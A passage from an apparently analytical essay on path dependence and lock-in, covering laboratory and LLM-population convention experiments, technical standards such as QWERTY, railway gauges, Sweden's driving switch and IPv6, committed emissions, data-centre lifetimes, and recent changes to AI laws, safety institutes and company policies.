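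Even if the estimate is right, it does not show how much of the mita's effect has been undone, because nobody measured household consumption on either side of the boundary in 1812. The estimated 25% gap could be half the size of the 1812 gap or the same size. Legally, the mita was completely reversed, since no district has had to send men to the mines for two centuries, and a dataset like Freitas-Groff's would list it as no longer in place. Measuring how far a rule's effects have been undone is separate from recording its repeal, and requires data on conditions both at the time of repeal and today.

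## Laboratory experiments and simulated populations

An experimenter can run the same small society dozens of times and change one thing at a time, whereas nobody can rerun the history of colonial Peru without the *mita*. The experimenter also sets the alternatives and knows which is better, so they don't have to infer from polls whether people are stuck with an arrangement or content with it. Studies of real markets rarely have these advantages. The economist Dylan Minor points out in Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* that researchers usually see only a snapshot of a market and can't be sure whether one product is taking over or several will coexist.

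### Groups of four

In *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested whether people stay on an inferior platform that had a head start. Eighty participants played in groups of four, each with two people of one type and two of another, like buyers and sellers. For the first five of 15 rounds, only one platform was open, usually the worse one. A rival then opened, and everyone chose between the two in each remaining round. Participants did this three times in changing groups, which produced 60 markets.

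In one version of Hossain and Morgan's experiment, each person earned 9 points a round if all four used the better platform and 7 if all four used the worse one. Anyone who left the worse platform alone earned 1. The first person to leave lost 6 points, which they could recover in three rounds once everyone followed. None of the 60 markets got stuck on the worse platform, according to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). A summary by HKUST (2010), Hossain's university at the time, adds that the better platform still reached 90% of the market after four rounds when it charged a higher entry fee. Hossain and Morgan concluded that lock-in was more a worry for theorists than a problem in real markets.

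Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 Norwegian business students. With the original payoffs, the better platform averaged 97% of the market in the last set of rounds. They then raised one payoff, so that a seller left alone with both buyers on the worse platform earned 19 points instead of 8, as did a buyer left alone with both sellers. This windfall could not last, because the trader who had left was earning 1 point and would do better to return. The better platform's average share fell to 36%, though in standard theory the change should make no difference. Heggedal and Helland think people repeat choices that earned them a lot before, so an occasional windfall draws them back to the worse platform.

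The head start also mattered more than Hossain and Morgan had found. With the raised payoffs, the better platform averaged 51% of the market if it had opened first and 24% if the worse one had. With the original payoffs, it averaged 99% and 93%. But even the markets that failed did not lock in, since their players could not settle on either platform. In the last set, 27% of players with the raised payoffs changed platform from one round to the next, compared with 4% of those with the original payoffs.

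Groups can get stuck when success depends on their least cooperative member. Brandts and Cooper, in *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), studied "firms" of four employees in which the lowest effort anyone made determined output. An outside manager set the bonus that employees received for output. With a low bonus, most groups settled at an inefficient level of effort. Raising the bonus increased effort, but a large increase in the bonus worked no better than a small one.

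The bonus increase probably worked mainly as a signal for everyone to try again at the same time, since the largest bonus did not persuade far more people to work than the smaller ones did. It should have if employees simply weighed the risks. Suppose an hour of effort costs an employee 5, and each hour worked by the least active of the four employees earns everyone a bonus of *B*. Someone who works 40 hours spends 200 and gets back 40*B* if the other three do the same, but nothing if one of them does no work. Working is therefore worthwhile if the chance that all three will work exceeds 5/*B*, which is 83% with a bonus of 6, 63% with a bonus of 8 and 36% with a bonus of 14.

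Brandts and Cooper found that lowering the bonus had little effect once a group had reached high effort. A temporary incentive can therefore cause a lasting change, and a group's behavior does not depend only on its current incentives.

### Committed minorities and harmful norms

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many committed people it takes to overturn a convention. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and each person proposed a name for it. Both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. After each group had settled on a name, the experimenters introduced confederates who always proposed the same alternative.

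In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31% of the total, most of the other participants adopted the new name. In the five where they made up 21% or less, an average of only 6% of the others were using it at the end. In one pair of groups, one additional confederate was enough to change the outcome.

A minority can get a group to adopt a new name because people remember only some of their encounters. Suppose each person remembers their last 12 encounters and switches if more than half used the new name. If a quarter of the group uses it, someone has about a 1.4% chance of remembering seven or more encounters with it. If 15% use it, the chance is about 0.07%. Each person who switches makes the next switch more likely. Centola and colleagues calculate that longer memories raise the required minority, and they do not expect 25% to apply everywhere.

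Neither name was better than the other, however, so the experiment measures how easily a minority can move people who have no preference between the options. Entrenchment concerns arrangements that people would rather change. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied that situation with 1,020 students in 54 groups, most with 20 members. Students were paired at random, and each chose blue or green. Everyone at first earned more from blue, and blue became the norm. Individual preferences then switched to green at random times until everyone preferred it, and participants knew that this would happen. A student whose partner chose the other colour paid a penalty, which rose with the number of people in the group who had chosen that other colour.

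Let *q* be the share choosing green, *b* the extra reward for choosing one's preferred colour, and *p* the maximum penalty. If the penalty is *p* times the share choosing the other colour, a person who chooses green meets someone choosing blue with probability 1 − *q* and then pays *p*(1 − *q*), so the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)². The expected penalty for choosing blue is *pq*². For someone who prefers green, switching pays when *b* exceeds the difference, *p*(1 − 2*q*), or when

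*q* > ½ − ½(*b*/*p*).

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, treat this tipping threshold as a measure of how entrenched a norm is. Some people will switch before the group reaches the threshold if they think they can hasten the change. At a threshold of 30%, *b* is 0.4*p*, and going first is worthwhile for anyone who expects to bring the change forward by 1.5 rounds. At 43%, *b* is only 0.14*p*, and they would have to expect to bring it forward by more than six rounds.

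None of the six groups with a 43% threshold abandoned blue, even when nearly all their members preferred green, whereas 11 of the 12 groups with thresholds of 30% or 23% did. In another six groups, participants chose the penalties themselves, and only one of these groups abandoned blue. People who still preferred blue set high penalties at first. Those who preferred green then raised theirs too, apparently to avoid losses during a period of mixed choices. People were especially likely to raise penalties after they had lost money through a mismatch.

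The theory correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of these 24 groups. But 16 of the other 30 groups abandoned blue, although their threshold was also 43%. Andreoni and colleagues had changed other conditions in these groups. Five of six groups switched after a poll in which members could say which colour they preferred, and four of six after the experimenters told them what most people preferred at each stage in other groups. Three of six switched when groups were smaller, three of six when the experimenters rewarded the earliest switchers, and only one of six when participants saw everyone's choices immediately. Immediate feedback reduced the number of attempts to switch, probably because people who tried could see that nobody was following them. A threshold based only on costs and benefits is therefore an incomplete measure of entrenchment, because a change in expectations can undo a norm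 while the threshold stays the same.

### Populations of language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar naming game with language models instead of people. In most runs, 24 copies of one model played in random pairs, choosing a letter from a list and remembering their last five encounters. They received their scores but no information that they belonged to a larger group. All four models tested formed group-wide conventions, three of them within about 15 rounds.

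Some letters won far more often than others, even when individual models had no initial preference. Llama 3.1, for example, chose between Q and M almost equally in its first encounter. But after two mismatches, a copy that had played M and then Q chose M 85% of the time, whereas a copy that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. Small asymmetries like this accumulated until M usually won. Testing a single copy with no history would not have revealed the bias.

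The bias also affected how hard each convention was to overturn. The share of committed agents needed ranged from 2%, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. Some of this range may come from the settings, since the model with the 2% result played in larger groups and had a shorter memory. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

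Critics have objected that the models could be reproducing published naming-game research from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Ashery and colleagues, 2025) responds to this objection. Reproducing published research could explain why conventions form, but it less easily explains the biases. In the standard theory, equivalent names are equally likely to win, and Centola's experiment put the minority needed to overturn a convention at about a quarter of the group. If the models were only repeating those results, the share needed should not be 2% in one case and 67% in another.

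People also interact with AI models, and *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this could lock in false beliefs. In the paper's mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. The people keep gathering evidence, the system learns from their beliefs, and they learn from its estimate. None of them takes into account that the system's estimate already reflects their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

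The result depends on how much weight the system gives each person's belief (λ₁) and how much weight each person gives the system's (λ₂). One unit of confidence passed from a person to the system and back to everyone becomes (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. If this number is below 1, the feedback fades and beliefs converge on the truth. If it is above 1, the feedback grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early errors are never corrected. With 100 people, this happens whenever both weights exceed 0.1. But Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust an opinion less when it comes from a larger group, and that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge counteract lock-in.

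They also used a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to simulate 100 people and an adviser. The simulated people discussed four contentious questions, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, while the adviser summarised their views and reported them back. Over the 200 rounds, opinions converged near one end of the scale on each question.

The evidence from real users is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of ChatGPT conversations from about 167,000 users of a site that provided access to it. On their main measure, the moral, political and religious concepts of GPT-4 users became less diverse over time, while those of GPT-3.5 users became more diverse. The data allowed them to test three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model, and the trend in diversity turned downward on all three. Among the heaviest users, all six measures of diversity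 declined after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. New versions differ from old ones in more than their training data, and any of these differences could change what people ask about.

None of the three parts tests whether a belief is hard to dislodge. The simulation could test this by giving the group strong contrary evidence after opinions converged, or by adding committed dissenters as Ashery and colleagues did. Without such a test, it shows convergence but not the resistance to change that lock-in also requires.

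### Why some groups escape

| Experiment | Group size | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and Morgan | 4 | A rival platform opens | 0 of 60 stuck on the worse platform |
| Heggedal and Helland | 4 | Same, with windfalls on the worse platform | Most markets settled on neither |
| Centola and colleagues | 20–30 | 25–31% committed to a new name | 5 of 5 changed |
| Centola and colleagues | 20–30 | 21% or fewer committed | 0 of 5 changed |
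| Andreoni and colleagues | 20 | Threshold of 23% or 30% | 11 of 12 changed |
| Andreoni and colleagues | 20 | Threshold of 43% | 0 of 6 changed |
| Andreoni and colleagues | 20 | Threshold of 43%, with a poll | 5 of 6 changed |
| Andreoni and colleagues | 20 | Participants set the penalties | 1 of 6 changed |

These experiments differ in several ways at once, so the most reliable comparisons are between conditions of the same experiment. They suggest that groups escape more easily when those who leave early lose little compared with what they could gain, when nobody profits from staying behind, and when people have reason to expect others to move with them. Hossain and Morgan's participants had all three advantages. The rival platform opened for everyone at the same moment, and only three other people had to move. Arthur's model of competing technologies doesn't contradict this experiment,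 because it describes a different situation, in which people arrive one at a time and can never change their choice.

A common signal is not always enough to make a group switch. Heggedal and Helland's groups also knew when the rival opened, but the windfalls still drew people back. A group can also switch without everyone agreeing that the new arrangement is better. Centola's confederates spread a name that had no advantage.

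### From the laboratory to real institutions

The participants had little at stake. The students Andreoni studied earned about $36 on average for a session of less than 75 minutes, so a failed attempt at change cost them a few dollars, whereas an official who defies an established rule can lose a career. Small stakes probably make people more willing to be the first to attempt change, but also give them less reason to want it, so it is unclear whether the experiments understate or overstate how hard institutions are to reverse.

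Short laboratory sessions are more likely to understate than overstate how hard institutions are to reverse. Hossain and Morgan's worse platform had a five-round head start, during which nobody bought equipment, trained staff or signed contracts that would lose their value after a switch. Coate and Morris's explanation for lasting subsidies depends on such investments. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* describes a 30-day experiment in which cooperative norms formed under a high risk of collective loss eroded less when the risk changed. But even a month is too short for people to build careers and businesses around a rule.

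The experiments also lack organised defenders of the established norm. Centola's confederates faced people who were willing to use whichever name their partner used, and no rival team was paid to protect the old one. Participants who set their own penalties in Andreoni's experiment came closer to defending a norm, but each acted alone. They couldn't campaign, exclude opponents or change how the group made decisions, as Fidesz did when it gave its appointees long terms and a veto over the budget.

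These percentages are even less useful where formal voting rules apply. A committed quarter of Centola's participants could overturn a convention because no one had to approve the change. In a parliament that needs a two-thirds vote to amend the constitution, a quarter of the members can't pass or block an amendment by themselves, however committed they are.

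## Technical standards and infrastructure that were or were not replaced

People who use a real standard, unlike participants in a laboratory experiment, have usually bought equipment or learned skills that a switch would make worthless. This stock of equipment and trained people, called the *installed base*, can grow for decades before anyone proposes a change. The difficulty of switching also depends on who can decide to switch and whether the old and new standards can work side by side.

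### The keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example of a standard that supposedly survived by accident. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose typewriter jammed when the typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams, and the arms maker Remington began producing the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival makers soon sold typewriters with no typebars to jam, some of which had a more sensible keyboard.

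QWERTY's small lead mattered because touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s, developed on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, more typists learned the layout, which led more offices to buy them. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, and employers had little incentive to pay for retraining because a typist could take the new skill to another firm. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines therefore began to offer QWERTY too.

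David also thought the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard layout, QWERTY. August Dvorak, an American professor, had helped design an alternative in the 1930s, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that retraining typists to use it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. But Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior.

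Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) describes the flaws in the Navy study. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard improved by 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute, while 18 who took further training on QWERTY improved by 28%. The report gave the first group's IQ and dexterity scores but not the second's, so the groups may have differed in ability. It also measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, but the QWERTY group's gain from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and reportedly ran this one himself.

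These flaws leave the Dvorak keyboard's advantage unproven, but they do not refute David's explanation of how QWERTY spread. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, tested several reported myths about the keyboard's origins and found strong support for David's arguments. QWERTY therefore reasonably supports the claim that a small early lead can settle a standard, but it does little to show that people get stuck with a bad one. If the alternative is hardly better, QWERTY may have lasted because few people want to replace it.

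Computers have removed most of the hardware cost of switching keyboard layouts. David mentions an Apple computer of the 1980s that could change layouts with a switch. But anyone who prefers Dvorak's layout must still set up every shared computer they use, and Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) argues that this repeated inconvenience matters more than the one-off effort of learning the layout.

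### Railway gauges

On 31 May 1886, railways across the American South stopped their trains and began moving one rail of each track three inches inwards. Within 36 hours, workers had narrowed 13,000 miles of track from 5 feet to 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the gauge used elsewhere in the country for trains to run through. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, estimates the cost at $1.2 million or more, a little over $90 a mile, based on one railway's spending. Another railway paid nearly twice as much per mile, but its total was still only about 1.6 times what the difference in gauge had been costing it each year.

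Before the conversion, moving trains between gauges was expensive because steam hoists at each junction had to lift the cars while workers swapped the wheel assemblies. The altered cars ran slowly, damaged the track and could tip over on bends.

A railway deep inside the South would not have gained by changing its gauge on its own, because it would have cut itself off from its neighbours. A railway on the edge would only have moved the break in gauge from one end of its line to the other. The southern railways could act together because most of them belonged to a cartel, which agreed on the change in July 1885 and set the date in February 1886. The cartel also kept freight prices up afterwards, so the railways could recover their costs. On the shorter routes that Gross studied, the railways' share of freight rose from 40% to 56% as they took traffic from steamships, but total shipments did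 not noticeably grow.

Gross thinks the conversion might not have happened at that time or on that scale without collusion or mergers. But two major lines outside the cartel had already converted, in 1881 and 1885, which put pressure on their competitors, so a slower conversion without the cartel seems possible.

Puffert (2001), in *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, modelled why some regions convert and others do not. The model has 256 local railways on a grid, each of which chooses a broad or narrow gauge when it is built. In one run, this produced a broad-gauge network of 160 railways and two separate narrow-gauge networks of 81 and 15. Each additional railway in a network is worth 0.08 to a member, and conversion costs 10. For a railway with as many neighbours on one gauge as on the other, the gain from leaving the smallest network is

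0.08 × (160 − 15) = 11.6,

so it converts. The same railway in the network of 81 would gain only 0.08 × (160 − 81) = 6.3, so it keeps its gauge. The result also depends on small events. When Puffert altered the run so that a single railway chose narrow instead of broad, the two narrow networks joined up and eventually every railway became narrow.

Australia still has different railway gauges because its colonies built separate systems and could not agree on how to share the cost of unifying them. The estimated cost rose from at most £20,000 in 1853 to £2.4 million by 1897 and £12.1 million by 1913. The national government built standard-gauge routes between state capitals from 1957 to 1982, but many other lines kept their old gauges. Spain had not converted its main network to standard gauge when Puffert wrote, because of the estimated $5 billion cost. But during routine maintenance it was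 installing sleepers that fit both gauges, which made a later conversion cheaper without committing the country to one.

### Sweden changes sides

Drivers on the same road have to use the same side, whereas railways with different gauges can meet at a junction. Sweden drove on the left until 1967, although its neighbours on the continent drove on the right. In a non-binding referendum in 1955 with a turnout of 53%, about 83% voted against changing, according to MDWiki's *1955 Swedish driving side referendum*. But Parliament approved the change in 1963 by almost six to one. The Nordic Council and the Council of Europe had urged it, and traffic across Sweden's borders was growing fast.

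Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* describes more than four years of preparation. Workers installed or replaced about 220,000 signs and altered some 800 traffic signals. They painted the new road markings in white, and drivers followed the old yellow ones until the change. At 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967, the country's 2 million vehicles changed sides. Most places stopped traffic for five hours, and Stockholm stopped it for 28.

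Sweden's switch to driving on the right cost over 600 million kronor, or about 300 kronor (then $60) per vehicle. Earlier estimates were 16 million kronor in 1943, 27 million in 1946 and 215 million in 1959. Inflation explains some of the rise, but Sweden also had more vehicles and roads to adapt each time it put off the decision. Most Swedish cars already had their steering wheels on the left, which suits driving on the right, and this kept the cost from being even higher.

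Almost two months after the change, 57% of Swedes favoured it and 20% opposed it. Baldwin suggests that Swedes may simply have accepted the inevitable. By then the money had been spent, and going back would have meant paying for another conversion. Freitas-Groff, by contrast, found no evidence in American referendums that people come to like the policy they have.

### The internet's addresses

The internet's older addressing system, IPv4, has room for about 4 billion addresses. In 1994 engineers settled on a replacement, IPv6, with vastly more, but no parliament or cartel can order the whole internet to switch. Devices that use only IPv4 cannot communicate directly with devices that use only IPv6, so many networks run both. In the early 1990s nobody expected the transition to take more than five years, but APNIC Labs (2025), which measures internet use, describes it as a fifty-year process.

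*18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of Google's users who reach it over IPv6 first exceeded 50% on 28 March 2026. The share was 73% in France and 72% in India, but only 10% in Spain and 4% in Egypt. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (APNIC, 2026) gives a lower worldwide figure of 42% because it weights each country by its number of internet users. IPv6's share of traffic can be lower still, and was only about 10% at a large exchange in Seattle, according to *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (Bush, 2026).

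Networks have managed without a full transition to IPv6 by letting many devices share one IPv4 address. *IP Addresses through 2025* (Huston, 2026) estimates that more than 30 billion devices now share about 3 billion addresses. The price of an IPv4 address has fallen from $45–60 at the end of 2021 to an average of about $22, so the shortage that IPv6 was meant to solve has become less pressing. A network can adopt address sharing on its own, but the benefits of IPv6 depend on other networks adopting it too. APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) projects full adoption in late 2045 if the recent trend continues in a straight line.

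The benefits of switching to IPv6 may still exceed the costs. A study for the US government put the American cost at $25.4 billion over 25 years, or about $1 billion a year, according to Route Fifty's *Don't look for rapid ROI from IPv6* (2006). Tassey (2005), in *IPv6 Economic Impact Assessment*, put the potential benefits at over $10 billion a year, but these came from applications that did not yet exist in well-defined form. Some of the benefits would also go to people who had not paid for the switch.

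Page's work on path dependence suggests that an arrangement should be easier to replace if its rival can run alongside it for a while. The transition from IPv4 to IPv6 supports only part of this idea. Networks could adopt IPv6 without anyone's permission, which made the transition easier to start. But early adopters still needed IPv4 to reach everyone who had not switched, and having to pay for both systems made the transition harder to finish.

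### Who loses, who pays and who moves first

| Change | Installed base | Who could decide | Could old and new coexist? | Time taken | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY to Dvorak | About 5,000 QWERTY machines in 1880, far more by the 1930s | Typists and employers | Yes | Never happened | Mainly retraining |
| Gauge of the American South | 13,000 miles of track | A cartel of railways | With hoists at junctions | 36 hours, after 10 months' planning | At least $1.2 million |
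| Australian gauges | Separate colonial, later state, networks | Several governments | With breaks in gauge | Unfinished after more than a century | Estimated at £12.1 million in 1913 |
| Swedish traffic | 2 million vehicles | Parliament | No | One morning, after four years' preparation | Over 600 million kronor |
| IPv4 to IPv6 | Over 30 billion devices today | Each network | Yes, by running both | About half complete after three decades | Estimated at $25.4 billion for the US |

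The costs in the table are mostly for physical conversion. A switch can also involve lost investment, coordination and compensation, and a high cost of one kind does not imply a high cost of another.

*Lost investment* is the future use that people give up when they discard equipment or skills early. A bus scrapped with one year left represents one year's lost service, however much it cost. Sweden retired only about 1,000 buses at least a year early, and the southern railways kept their rails. QWERTY typists, by contrast, would have had to give up a skill they could have used for the rest of their careers.

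*Coordination* includes planning, persuading people to switch together and running two systems in the meantime. It was manageable in Sweden and the American South because one body could set a date for everyone. It has been the main difficulty for IPv6, where each network decides for itself.

*Compensation* is money that the winners pay the losers. It does not use up resources as rebuilding a bus does, but a switch may fail without it. Suppose converting a railway costs its owner 30 and benefits the owner by 10 and a neighbouring railway by 40. The conversion is worthwhile overall, but the owner will refuse unless the neighbour contributes at least 20. In 1866 two American railways paid a Canadian line between them to add a third rail so that their trains could run through. Australia's governments spent decades arguing over a similar bargain.

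### Why famous cases mislead

QWERTY became famous because it seemed to show that people can get stuck with an inferior product. Successful replacements attract less attention because they leave no puzzle to explain. Reason points out that personal computers replaced mainframes and Windows replaced DOS, although mainframes and DOS had large installed bases.

Baldwin lists Great Britain, Ireland, Cyprus, Malta and Iceland as the places in Europe that still drove on the left after Sweden's change, with Iceland due to switch in 1968. All are islands. Portugal, Austria, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had switched earlier in the century. The rule of the road was therefore not especially hard to change where a country had land borders with neighbours that drove on the other side. Someone who looked only at a famous case such as Britain, rather than at every case in the region, would probably conclude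 the opposite.

The Netherlands, the German state of Baden and Britain's Great Western Railway all gave up their own railway gauges, while Russia and Spain kept theirs. These cases can't be used to estimate a general rate of replacement, because railways gain unusually large benefits from a common standard. To estimate that rate, researchers would need to list the standards in use at some date and follow all of them, as Lewis did with American agencies.

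### Towns that outlasted their purpose

A city's location can outlast its buildings. In the south-eastern United States, rapids stopped boats going upriver at the fall line. Traders carried their goods around the rapids, a practice called *portage*, and towns grew up at these points. Canals and railways later made portage unnecessary. In *Portage and Path Dependence* (2012), Bleakley and Lin compared places where a river crosses the fall line with other places along the line and along the same rivers. They found that people still cluster at the old portage sites, long after the original advantage disappeared.

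A likely explanation is that people and firms stay at these sites to be near each other, so each has a reason to stay as long as the others do. Worn-out docks and warehouses can't explain why they stay, since few of them would still be useful today. The sites may also have some other advantage, such as being good places to build bridges, but the comparisons along the same rivers make this less likely.

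Davis and Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) examined whether cities recover after suddenly losing people and buildings. American bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half the structures in 66 Japanese cities. Davis and Weinstein used deaths and destroyed buildings to isolate the population change due to bombing, then tested whether it predicted growth after the war. A coefficient of 0 would mean that the population losses were permanent, and a coefficient of −1 would mean that cities fully recovered. The estimate was close to −1, and most cities returned to their earlier rank by size within about 15 years.

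Davis and Weinstein attribute the recovery of Japanese cities mainly to lasting advantages of location, such as harbours and flat land. The portage towns suggest that a location can also keep its population after its natural advantage has gone. Japanese cities may have recovered partly because residents expected their neighbours to return, or because they still owned land there. In both cases, the city could survive without its original structures, so the cost of replacing them would be a poor measure of how hard the city was to move.

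### Emissions from plants that already exist

Existing infrastructure can also commit its owners to future activity. Climate researchers measure this as *committed emissions*, the amount that existing power plants, factories and vehicles will emit if they are used for their normal lifetimes. The researchers multiply each one's expected annual emissions by the years it has left, then add up the results. A power plant that emits 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and has 24 years left has committed emissions of 96 million tonnes. If it closes ten years early, the figure falls to 56 million.

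In *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, Tong and colleagues (2019) estimated that the world's existing energy infrastructure would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over its remaining lifetime. The estimate ranged from 226 billion to 1,479 billion tonnes, depending on assumptions about lifetimes and rates of use. Power plants planned or under construction would add another 188 billion. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2022 assessment gave a central estimate of 660 billion tonnes for existing infrastructure.

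The range is wide partly because a modest change in plant lifetime has a large effect. Suppose a country has built the same number of identical plants every year for 40 years, and each normally runs for 40 years. If it closes them at 30, the oldest quarter shut immediately and every other plant loses ten years, so committed emissions fall to (30/40)², or 56%, of their original level. If all the plants were ten years old, the same policy would cut their remaining lives from 30 years to 20, and 67% of the emissions would remain. Committed emissions are therefore an estimate of what plants will emit if nobody closes them early, and some of those emissions can still be avoided.

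### AI data centres

The same method can show how long an AI data centre commits its owner to using it, but the data centre's parts have very different lifetimes. According to their annual reports for 2024, Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened that of most of its servers to five and a half years. Accounting lives are only a rough guide, since a chip may work for longer or become uneconomic sooner. Amazon spreads the cost of buildings over up to 40 years, and grid connections and gas-fired power plants can also last for decades.

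Suppose a data centre costs 100, of which 60 is for chips that last 5 years, 24 for a building that lasts 30, and 16 for a power plant and grid connection that last 40. If each part loses value evenly, the remaining value is about 74 after two years and 34 after five, when the chips need replacing. Buying another 60 of chips raises it to 94. The cost of leaving therefore rises and falls with each generation of chips, whereas increasing returns would make it rise steadily. A rule that takes effect just before the owner replaces the chips would destroy much less investment than one that takes effect just after.

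Some of the remaining 34 might not be lost. Another business could use the building or the grid connection, and the power plant could sell electricity to other customers. The data centre's long-lived parts therefore commit its owner to AI less firmly than its power plant commits the region to burning gas.

When a company's chip purchases have been growing rapidly, its installed chips are newer on average and have more of their normal lives left. If a company buys the same number every year and each lasts five years, 40% of its chips will still be within their normal lives three years after it stops buying. If its purchases had been doubling every year, the figure would be 77%. In both cases, all the chips would be past their normal lives after five years. Even if everyone obeyed a halt to chip sales, it would take longer to reduce computing capacity after a boom than after steady investment.

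## What has happened so far to laws, agencies and companies' rules for AI

A halt to chip sales would last only as long as the rule that imposed it. Governments and AI companies have written most of their rules for AI since 2023, and have already changed many of them. The companies that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

| Case | Adopted | Who can change it | Attempt | Time to change | What remained |
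|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | The president | Revoked, January 2025 | 15 months | Some rules for agencies, rewritten |
| UK AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Ministers | Renamed, February 2025 | 15 months | Model testing |
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | The Commerce Department | Renamed, June 2025 | 19 months | Model testing |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | August 2024 | Commission, Parliament and member states | Postponed, July 2026 | 24 months | The duties, with later dates |
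| US state AI laws | Mostly since 2024 | Each state, or Congress by overriding them | Two failures in Congress in 2025 | – | The laws |
| OpenAI's cap on investors' returns | 2019 | OpenAI, with two attorneys general | Removed, October 2025 | 6½ years | The nonprofit's power to appoint directors |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | September 2023 | Anthropic's board | Dropped, February 2026 | 29 months | Testing and published reports |
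| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | 2023 | Large majorities of shareholders and directors | None known | – | Its power to elect most directors |
| Claude in the US Defense Department | 2024 | The department | Ended, October 2026 | About 7 months from the decision | Other companies' models |

These cases are few and not a random sample, so the share that changed is not a hazard rate. Most are included because someone tried to change them, and rules that nobody challenges get little coverage. All but OpenAI's cap date from 2023 or later, so they mostly show what happens to a rule in its first three years, which is when executive orders, at least, are most likely to be reversed.

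### Repeal, delay, narrowing and renaming

President Biden's executive order, signed on 30 October 2023, is the only one of the government cases that ended outright. According to the Conference Board, it contained principles for governing AI, provisions for developers to share safety information with the government, instructions to agencies to study the risks, and protections for workers and consumers. On his first day back in office, 448 days after Biden signed it, Donald Trump revoked it through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cites only the president's own authority. A later letter to Congress, the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), confirms both dates.

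Thrower found that most executive orders survive the next presidential term, but the other party had won the election after Biden's AI order, and Trump's team had signalled the repeal during the transition. The order was fully repealed, but some of its effects remained. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced the Biden administration's guidance on how agencies should use AI, and the new version kept a chief AI officer in each agency and minimum safeguards for high-impact uses.

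No statute protected the British and American AI safety institutes, but both survived under new names. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security and none on bias or free speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It stayed in the Commerce Department, kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and became responsible for assessing foreign AI systems.

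The British and American bodies were renamed but kept their main work, so neither ended by Lewis's test for American agencies. A researcher who searched for government bodies with "AI safety" in their names would nevertheless record two closures. The British institute also gave up some of the subjects it had covered, while the American change was partly an expansion.

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI according to its risks, came into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were to apply in two stages, on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first stage was due.

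The same amendment banned apps that produce fake nude images of real people, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Both loosening and tightening the Act required a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the European Parliament, and the votes of at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the population. A researcher counting amendments would record one change to the Act and miss that it loosened some rules and tightened others.

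Delaying a duty may make its later repeal more likely, even though the text stays in place. Suppose a duty costs a company 10 to prepare for and 2 a year after that. Before the duty applies, repeal would save an unprepared company 12 in the first year. Once the company has prepared, repeal would save it only 2, and it might even prefer to keep a duty that new competitors would have to spend 10 to meet. Coate and Morris's model of subsidies has the same mechanism. A postponed duty gains such defenders only among companies that prepared early. Nobody can yet tell whether Europe will keep its new dates.

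### Attempts to override the states

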